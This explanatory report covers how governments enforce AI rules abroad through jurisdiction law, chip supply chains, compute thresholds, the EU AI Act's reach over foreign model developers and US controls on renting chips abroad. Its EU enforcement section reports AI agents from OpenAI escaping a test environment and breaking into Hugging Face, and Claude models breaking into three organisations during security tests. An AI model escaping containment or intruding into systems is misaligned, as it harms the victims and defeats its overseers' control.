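# Enforcing AI rules across borders through chips, data centres, electricity and capital

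## How a rule made in one country reaches a data centre in another

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and most of the powerful ones are in data centres, large buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The companies that train or run AI models often own neither the building nor the chips. They rent the processing power, called compute, over a network, and the data centre may be in a country where neither the renter nor the provider has its headquarters. Some of the activity a government wants to regulate therefore happens in other countries. A safety rule might require developers everywhere to test their models for dangerous abilities, and an export control might aim to keep advanced chips away from a rival's army. Both are extraterritorial rules, which one country applies to conduct in another.

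A government cannot send inspectors to a data centre abroad without the consent of the host state, the country in which the data centre stands. But it may control access to something that the data centre needs or its owner wants, such as chips, capital, electricity or customers. An enforcement point is any place in the supply of compute, power or money where a government can detect or stop a violation. Most of the evidence on how well enforcement points work comes from export controls on chips. Governments have barely tried to enforce AI safety rules abroad, so conclusions about those rules rest partly on analogy with chip controls. The analogy is imperfect because a developer who skips a safety test, unlike a smuggler, has no physical goods to hide.

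### Writing a rule and acting on it

International law treats writing a rule very differently from enforcing it, and the standard source for the distinction is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

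France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to try a foreigner for what he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey answered that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Court sided with Turkey: states have "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people, property and acts abroad. But the Court also set a limit, which matters more for data centres. Unless a custom or treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey had kept within that limit because it arrested Demons after he came to Turkey. If the Lotus had turned back for France, Turkey's criminal code would have been the same, but Turkey could not have arrested him.

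Lawyers call the power to make such rules prescriptive jurisdiction and the power to carry them out enforcement jurisdiction. According to the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law*, states in practice claim less power to make rules than the Lotus judgment would allow. They usually rely on a recognised link to the conduct, for example that it took place or had effects on their territory, that one of their nationals or companies was behind it, or that it threatened their security. The limit the judgment set on enforcement in 1927 still holds, and Ryngaert lists inspecting facilities, making arrests and seizing evidence among the acts it covers.

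A court can order a company within its reach to hand over data that the company stores on a server abroad. No official crosses a border, and Western states increasingly issue or plan such orders, but Ryngaert considers their legality an open question. This matters in practice for AI rules because a data centre operator's records of who rented which chips, and when, are the evidence a foreign regulator would want.

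Governments more commonly get round this limit by attaching the rule to something that does enter their territory. The EU requires foreign technology companies that want European customers to follow its data protection law, and it sets similar conditions on imports of timber and certain minerals. Recital 22 of its AI Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), likewise extends the law to providers in other countries when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. This works when companies cannot do without the government's market. Other governments have less leverage. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites lawyers in Italy and South Korea who had no way to make websites hosted in the United States take down material about their countries' citizens. Nico Krisch argues in *Jurisdiction Unbound* that the picture of equal sovereigns marking out their spheres is misleading, because in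 practice a few powerful countries set and implement the rules for everyone's markets.

### One chip, from design to customer

Following a single AI chip through its supply chain helps show which countries have power over a data centre. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the chain into companies that design chips, those that fabricate them, those that deploy them and those that use the result. Nvidia, the market leader in design, is American, so the United States can refuse a licence to export the chip. TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan, whose government could also block the shipment. TSMC prints the circuit patterns with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the Netherlands withheld a machine, this chip would not be affected, but a chipmaker could produce fewer others in later years. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks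 of memory that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, and most of that comes from South Korea.

The suppliers of wafers, photomasks and special gases are further up the supply chain. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) places them in China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, the main target of the American export controls, therefore has leverage over the same supply chain.

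A server maker then mounts the chip in a server alongside several others. The country where the server is assembled can demand the maker's sales records, and customs officers at each port along the route can open the shipment. Diversion becomes possible at this stage, meaning that someone can move the goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared.

Suppose the crate of chips goes where the papers say, to a data centre in Brazil. Brazil is now the host state, so it can inspect the building and order the grid company to cut off the electricity. A French company operates the data centre, and France can give that company orders. The customer is an Indian developer who pays a monthly fee to use the chips remotely, and India can regulate that developer. Whether an export rule written for shipments of chips also covers renting remote access to them is a separate legal question.

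Controls applied later in this chain are more targeted and take effect faster. Withholding a lithography machine in the Netherlands affects every customer of a chipmaker years later, while an operator that closes an account affects one customer the same afternoon.

### Why governments reach for compute

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and compute, and a regulator could in principle act on any of them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a copy can cross a border in seconds without anybody noticing. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists four properties that make compute different. It can be detected, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power. People can be denied access to it, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. It can also be measured, and very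 few firms make the chips.

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, used to train a model. Lawmakers have used that total as a threshold. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip, and writers on AI law sometimes confuse the two. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's processing power with that of an Nvidia H100, launched in 2022. The conversion is rough because a chip that excels at one kind of task can do badly at another.

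A rough calculation connects these units. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, passing the European threshold after about 29 days and the old American one after about ten months. They would draw about 10 megawatts throughout, which the grid company would almost certainly notice.

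Regulators can use compute to control the largest models of the day, but it is a poor way to control small, specialised models, even dangerous ones. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, as Heim and colleagues point out. A hundred H100s could do that in a month on a tenth of a megawatt, which would not stand out in an office block. Better algorithms and chips also keep reducing the hardware and power needed for any given ability.

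How concentrated chipmaking is depends somewhat on what one counts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. For contract chipmaking of every kind, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, also counts companies that manufacture their own designs, and expects TSMC's share to be 44% for the year. TSMC also has new competition in the newest generation of chips, made with 2-nanometre processes. Intel and Samsung both brought such chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those were processors for laptops and phones, though, so they are weak evidence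 about who could replace TSMC in making AI chips.

Lithography is even more concentrated. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that ASML remains the only company that makes them commercially, though would-be competitors are emerging in the United States and China. Three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded shares of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the shares move quickly, but only among two South Korean companies and an American one. The Chinese firm CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the broader memory market over the same year but does not yet appear among the suppliers of high-bandwidth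 memory.

Concentration gives the home governments of these few companies an advantage, but it may last only until rivals catch up. It also encourages a simple form of evasion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction to get round checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped.

### Four governments and one building

In the Brazilian example, four governments can claim authority over the same facility. Brazil's claim rests on territory, France's on the operator's nationality, and India's on the customer's. The American claim is the least orthodox because it rests on the origin of the chip. Origin is not among the five main grounds for jurisdiction that Ryngaert lists, so Washington would probably have to appeal to national security or to conditions the buyer accepted with the export licence. The recognised grounds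 have no formal ranking, so Brazil's claim does not automatically prevail just because the building is there.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such claims overlap, using public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, probably an underestimate because China publishes so little. These figures are a first approximation, since investment is only a proxy for compute and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, they suggest that the operator's home state and the chip's country of origin are very often the same country. A company subject to American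 law may run a data centre even when another government pays for it, on its own soil, in the name of digital sovereignty.

As Richardson and colleagues stress, a government can have a claim without having control. Control depends on the government's power to enforce, on whether the company cooperates, and on existing agreements between states. Brazil can switch off the electricity but may not know who the customer is. France can order the operator to close the Indian developer's account, which works if the operator obeys and Brazil does not forbid it to. The United States can block the next shipment of chips, but those already installed will keep running. In principle, hosting data centres gives some leverage to states that have neither large AI developers nor a large market, but few can use it. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six leading cloud providers in October 2023, they found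 sites offering AI chips in only 30 countries.

Host states also have reasons to resist. France's AI Commission complained that the American executive order of 2023 would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. Bernabei and colleagues take this as a sign that even allies may refuse an American-led regime. Countries with young AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have more to lose from such a regime.

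### What enforcement requires

To enforce a rule against a data centre abroad, someone has to find the violation, identify who is responsible, stop it and penalise it. A government can rarely do all four alone.

Finding means learning that the chips or the training run exist. Large sites are easier to find because satellites can photograph the building and the grid company can see the electrical load, but neither can see what the chips are computing. The data centre's operator also knows which chips a customer uses, at what hours and with how much internet traffic. According to Heim and colleagues, that can be enough to tell the training of a model from its everyday use, since a model in use constantly exchanges data with its customers, while a training run mostly reads data stored on site.

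Identifying the responsible party is a separate problem, because a data centre's owner, its operator, the tenant and the tenant's parent company may be four firms in four countries, and the name on the contract may belong to a shell company. Suppliers can run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Without such checks, outsiders often cannot identify the parties. Richardson and colleagues found no operator in public sources for 53% of the projects in their sample, and tenants are harder to trace than operators.

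Stopping an activity requires physical or contractual control while it is happening. The host state and the operator have that control. A chip supplier mostly lacks it after delivery, but can stop a company from expanding by refusing to sell it more chips.

A country can enforce a penalty only if it can reach something, such as a person, a bank account, or sales that the company wants to keep. Turkey could arrest Lieutenant Demons because his ship put in at Constantinople, but a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the regulating country may never come within its reach. A penalty can also come too late. By the time a court fines a company for an unlawful training run, the model exists and others may have copied it. Heim and colleagues argue on similar grounds that punishment after the fact suits most harms from AI, but not those so large that no company could pay for them, where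 a government would have to act before the training run begins.

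## How the EU AI Act binds foreign developers

The EU AI Act binds foreign developers by setting conditions on access to about 450 million potential customers. A company that offers an AI model in the EU has to follow the Act's safety rules wherever it trained the model, and if it refuses, the EU can order it to take the model off the EU market. The Act doesn't give European officials the kind of control over chips in foreign data centres that the United States seeks through export licences.

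### Who has to comply

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". It applies regardless of where the chips used for the model are located. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether it is free or paid.

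Under Article 2, the Act applies to a foreign supplier of AI systems (the finished products built on models) if the systems' output is used in the EU. The duties on model developers apply only if the model itself is on the European market.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such risk. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, including its size, benchmark results and reach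 in the European market (WilmerHale, 2025).

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. The developer, not the representative, pays any fine.

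### What the AI Office can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities police most other uses of AI. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

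Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, without first showing that the model is dangerous.

None of these articles lets the AI Office enter a data centre. The 2026 amendments to the Act mention on-site inspections, but in connection with AI systems.

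The powers to enforce the Act against model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act but did not postpone these powers. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act as adopted still gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into line if they placed it on the market before August 2025.

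By early December 2026 the AI Office had questioned dozens of companies but had opened no formal proceedings against a model developer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a slightly later date and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among those the Commission questioned.

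OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to a formal case. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error gave them live internet access. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office later asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying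 that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

### A developer with no office in the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to find, and both want European customers. A harder case would be a developer with no office, staff or representative in the EU that runs 10,000 H100s in a third country for sixty days and notifies nobody. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

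Suppose first that the developer sells the model to European businesses over the internet. The Act plainly applies, and the developer has broken it by failing to notify and to appoint a representative. But the AI Office has to notice the breach, and the system relies heavily on developers reporting themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November 2026 in which several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that news of even the Hugging Face break-in reached Brussels through a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

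The AI Office can also learn of possible violations through reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with a developer and another for companies that build products on its model. The public complaints form does not cover the duties on model developers. A panel of 60 outside experts, some of whom specialise in measuring compute, can also alert the Office to a systemic risk. The Office's own capacity is more limited. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

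Once the AI Office knows about a model, it can classify the model as a systemic risk without waiting for a notification, and demand the training records. A developer that refused to send them could be fined, but the AI Office cannot search for records held in the developer's country. Testing the model is easier because anyone in Brussels can buy access to it, although the AI Office would learn much less from a customer account than from the source code.

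Collecting the fine would be difficult. If the developer has a worldwide turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the ceiling is €15 million. Courts in the member states can enforce a Commission fine against assets in the EU, which might be a bank account or unpaid invoices to European customers, but courts elsewhere do not usually collect another government's penalties. An order to withdraw the model would probably hurt the developer more, since European businesses would be reluctant to keep buying from it. However, Article 93 applies only to the developer. If the developer kept selling, the AI Office would depend on payment companies, resellers and customers to stop dealing with it.

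The Act may also bind a developer that sells nothing in the EU but publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Free distribution can count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that this exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model would therefore have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative, just as if it charged for the model.

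The AI Office could learn more about this model's abilities than about those of a model sold over the internet, because it could download the weights and run any test on them. It could also partly check the training compute, which a common rule of thumb estimates as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The parameter count is visible in the downloaded file. A conventional model with 220 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP at about 7.6 trillion tokens, so the AI Office would only have to establish whether the developer had used more data than that. The file does not show how much data was used, and the developer might not disclose it.

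Withdrawal would achieve little after publication, because thousands of people might already have copies even if hosting platforms deleted the file. The developer has no European revenue, so a court would also have little to seize. Regulators would therefore have almost no way to enforce the Act against this developer, even though it applies.

The EU has little claim, even on paper, over a developer that uses its model only outside the EU. The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model that is not on the EU market, however much compute went into it. The developer's customers outside the EU might use the model to write reports for European clients, which could bring the customers' AI systems under other parts of the Act, but the reports would not trigger the developer's duty to notify.

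The Hugging Face break-in has made this boundary less certain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that developers never release. She cites OpenAI's finding that a model reserved for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, found four possible readings of Article 2 that would cover internal use, along with objections based on the research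 exemptions.

The Commission has a reasonable argument against OpenAI because OpenAI has systemic-risk models on the European market, and Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess risks from development as well as from sale. The argument against the developer in this example is much weaker, because the Commission would have to maintain that an escaped model had been "placed on the market", which the Act defines as commercial supply. Even if the EU's judges agreed, the developer would have no European sales to lose.

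### Energy reports from data centres

A separate EU law, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires owners and operators of data centres in the EU to report each site's energy performance every year if its installed computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts. Roughly 500 H100s draw that much power, and they would need about nineteen months of continuous training to reach 10^25 FLOP. The duty therefore covers sites far smaller than those where developers train the largest models.

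Lev, Hodges and Neal give 15 September 2024 as the first reporting deadline. They explain that the Commission publishes the results for the EU and for each member state, broken down by data centre size. The size classes range from 100 to 500 kilowatts, which is below the threshold for compulsory reporting, up to 10 megawatts and above. A reader could see from the public figures that a country's large data centres had used more electricity, but not which data centre was responsible.

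The AI Office would need the reports on individual sites, but neither the directive nor the AI Act gives it a right to them. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which runs the database, but operators submit the data for energy policy, and the Commission would probably need a further legal basis to use it against their customers. An annual energy total would also arrive long after a two-month training run and would not identify who had rented the chips. The directive does not apply to data centres abroad, so it would not require a report on the site used by the developer in the example.

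### Whether firms comply, withhold or object

The main reason to expect foreign developers to comply is the revenue they would lose by leaving the EU market. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue, €4 billion of it from the EU, would face a fine of at most €600 million, but leaving would lose it €4 billion in revenue every year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly predicted to Help Net Security that companies would worry less about fines than about orders to stop using a system until it complies.

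Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both. Signing is easy, however, and more than 30 companies had still not published a training summary a year after that duty began. Some may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models.

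Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next model for images and text in Europe, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The dispute mainly concerned data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The case therefore shows that a large developer will give up part of the market, but not that the AI Act would make it do so. Withholding a model can also leave Europeans at risk, because a dangerous model sold elsewhere can still help someone attack a European hospital, even though the company has complied fully with the Act.

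The third option is to get a government to object. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". That dispute was not about the AI Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against them could make it worse. The Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and would need American support to get one.

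Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. If the Commission delays its decision on OpenAI and Anthropic until late January, almost all of that period will have passed without a formal case.

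## How the United States controls AI chips rented abroad

The AI Act has little effect on a developer that sells nothing in Europe, but the United States can still restrict that developer through its hardware. The developer probably trains on American-designed chips, which remain subject to American export law after they leave the country. Until November 2026, though, the law had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

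The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, regulates remote access to chips through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the data centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, remote access to more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule is an end-use control, which depends on what the goods are for and applies whatever country they go to.

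### Why renting escaped the controls

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology cross a border. A company that rents a chip abroad receives none of these, only the results of the chip's calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

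In October 2023 the bureau restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. It did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it, and many companies assumed that it was not. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, although a company that could rent chips openly had less reason to smuggle them. The import figures alone do not distinguish chips that were smuggled from chips that were rented out.

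In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was never enforced, but the bureau did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that during those eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance.

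### A threshold of about 750 chips

The new licence requirement applies above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is the measure of a chip in US export rules. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned.

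The National Law Review uses a more exact figure of 15,832 for the H100, so it takes 758 of them to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. At about a kilowatt each, they draw about 0.76 megawatts. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed, either 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice that amount, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. In guidance from May 2025, the bureau had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, about thirteen times the power of 758 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers too small to identify from satellite images or through grid companies, so enforcement has to rely on business records.

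The threshold applies to the computing power that companies from the restricted countries receive, not to the size of the whole site. Suppose an operator in Norway has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips provide 7.9 million TPP, so a supplier can ship more chips to the site without a licence. If the Chinese customer expands to 800 chips, the total rises to 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. Because the requirement depends on what the data centre does, it seems to cover the entire next shipment, including chips that the operator intends for Norwegian hospitals.

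The operator cannot avoid this by moving half of the customer's work to a second site in Sweden, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The firm says it is less clear whether an operator must add together the chips it rents to separate restricted customers. If so, two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would put the operator over the threshold.

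A Chinese company might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator would be below the threshold and unaware of the other nine. Splitting a single training run among distant sites is difficult, and connecting the sites to do so might turn them into linked data centres. A finished model can run without such a connection because each site can have its own copy.

The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because, as the National Law Review points out, nobody has exported them. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, though American investigators can get a court order for the operator's records there.

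The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to the bureau.

### Tracing the customer to its owner

The rule covers any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, wherever the customer itself is located. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of the embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese. The bureau also expects checks for indirect ownership and control, to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and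 spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent", because it includes control as well as ownership.

The rule also covers the customer's customers. If an Indian developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese bank, the supplier needs a licence just as it would if the bank had rented them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the same can apply when the developer only provides a model to a Chinese company. That could make the rule very broad, because many developers sell model access to anyone who opens an account. If a small share of the Indian developer's users were Chinese companies, the Norwegian operator would have trouble working out how many of its chips served them.

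### When the data centre will not answer

A supplier needs a licence under this control only if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to such a data centre. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable. Because this test can reward suppliers for not asking questions, the bureau expects them to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that promises its customers secrecy may then be unable to buy from any major supplier.

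Chips already in place can also come under the rule. Suppose the Norwegian operator had no Chinese customers when its chips arrived, but signs one two years later and rents it 800 H100s. The bureau treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives a similar example of a chip that never moves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that whoever has the chips must get the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this requirement.

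The bureau treats a new rental contract as a transfer of goods, so it can apply a law about goods to what is in effect a service. If the Norwegian operator has no American owners, staff or customers, the American claim over it rests only on the origin of the chips, as in the Brazilian example. The claim holds even if the chips are put into a foreign-made server. American export law often disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but a company that knows of a restricted use cannot rely on that exemption here.

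Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that the data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". The bureau has not defined "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it has the 12 million threshold in mind. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the bureau also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. Katten notes that the rule appears to contradict itself, because it exempts recommender systems but its preamble indicates that operators serving them need a licence after 90 days.

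The bureau also maintains that some rentals were illegal all along. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 are hard to reconcile with them. The older control would apparently cover small sites too, because it depends on the customer's share of the computing power. A Chinese company using 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s would be far below the new threshold but above 50%.

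### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Exports to about 40 countries already required such a licence, according to Legal 500, including the United Arab Emirates, where approved buyers are exempt. In reviewing applications, the bureau will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to another analysis in the National Law Review (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to help American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

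Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence. In return, their suppliers must send the bureau monthly reports listing the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American company in Brazil would therefore not need the licence that the French operator described earlier would need for its next shipment. The American company would still need a licence to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese customer, because the exemption does not cover the data centre control. The monthly reports would not identify that customer, since they record only chip deliveries and not later rentals.

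### What suppliers and cloud companies can see

Private companies do most of the checking, and each sees only part of the chain. A server maker knows which data centre bought its servers but not who logs in to them. The data centre's operator sees how each account uses the chips and can ask the customer for ownership records. If the customer is a reseller, the operator may see a single large account, and only the reseller knows who is behind it. If the customer is a developer, the operator would have to ask whom the developer trains models for.

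Katten advises operators to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, to reserve the right to audit and suspend customers, and to track each customer group's computing power across linked sites. It recommends similar checks to lenders. These precautions should work reasonably well when a customer is careless or has a complicated but honest ownership structure, but less well when a customer lies. For example, a Chinese company could have a nominee in Singapore hold its shares, and the operator would need an investigator or an insider's tip to discover the real owner. The operator also earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate.

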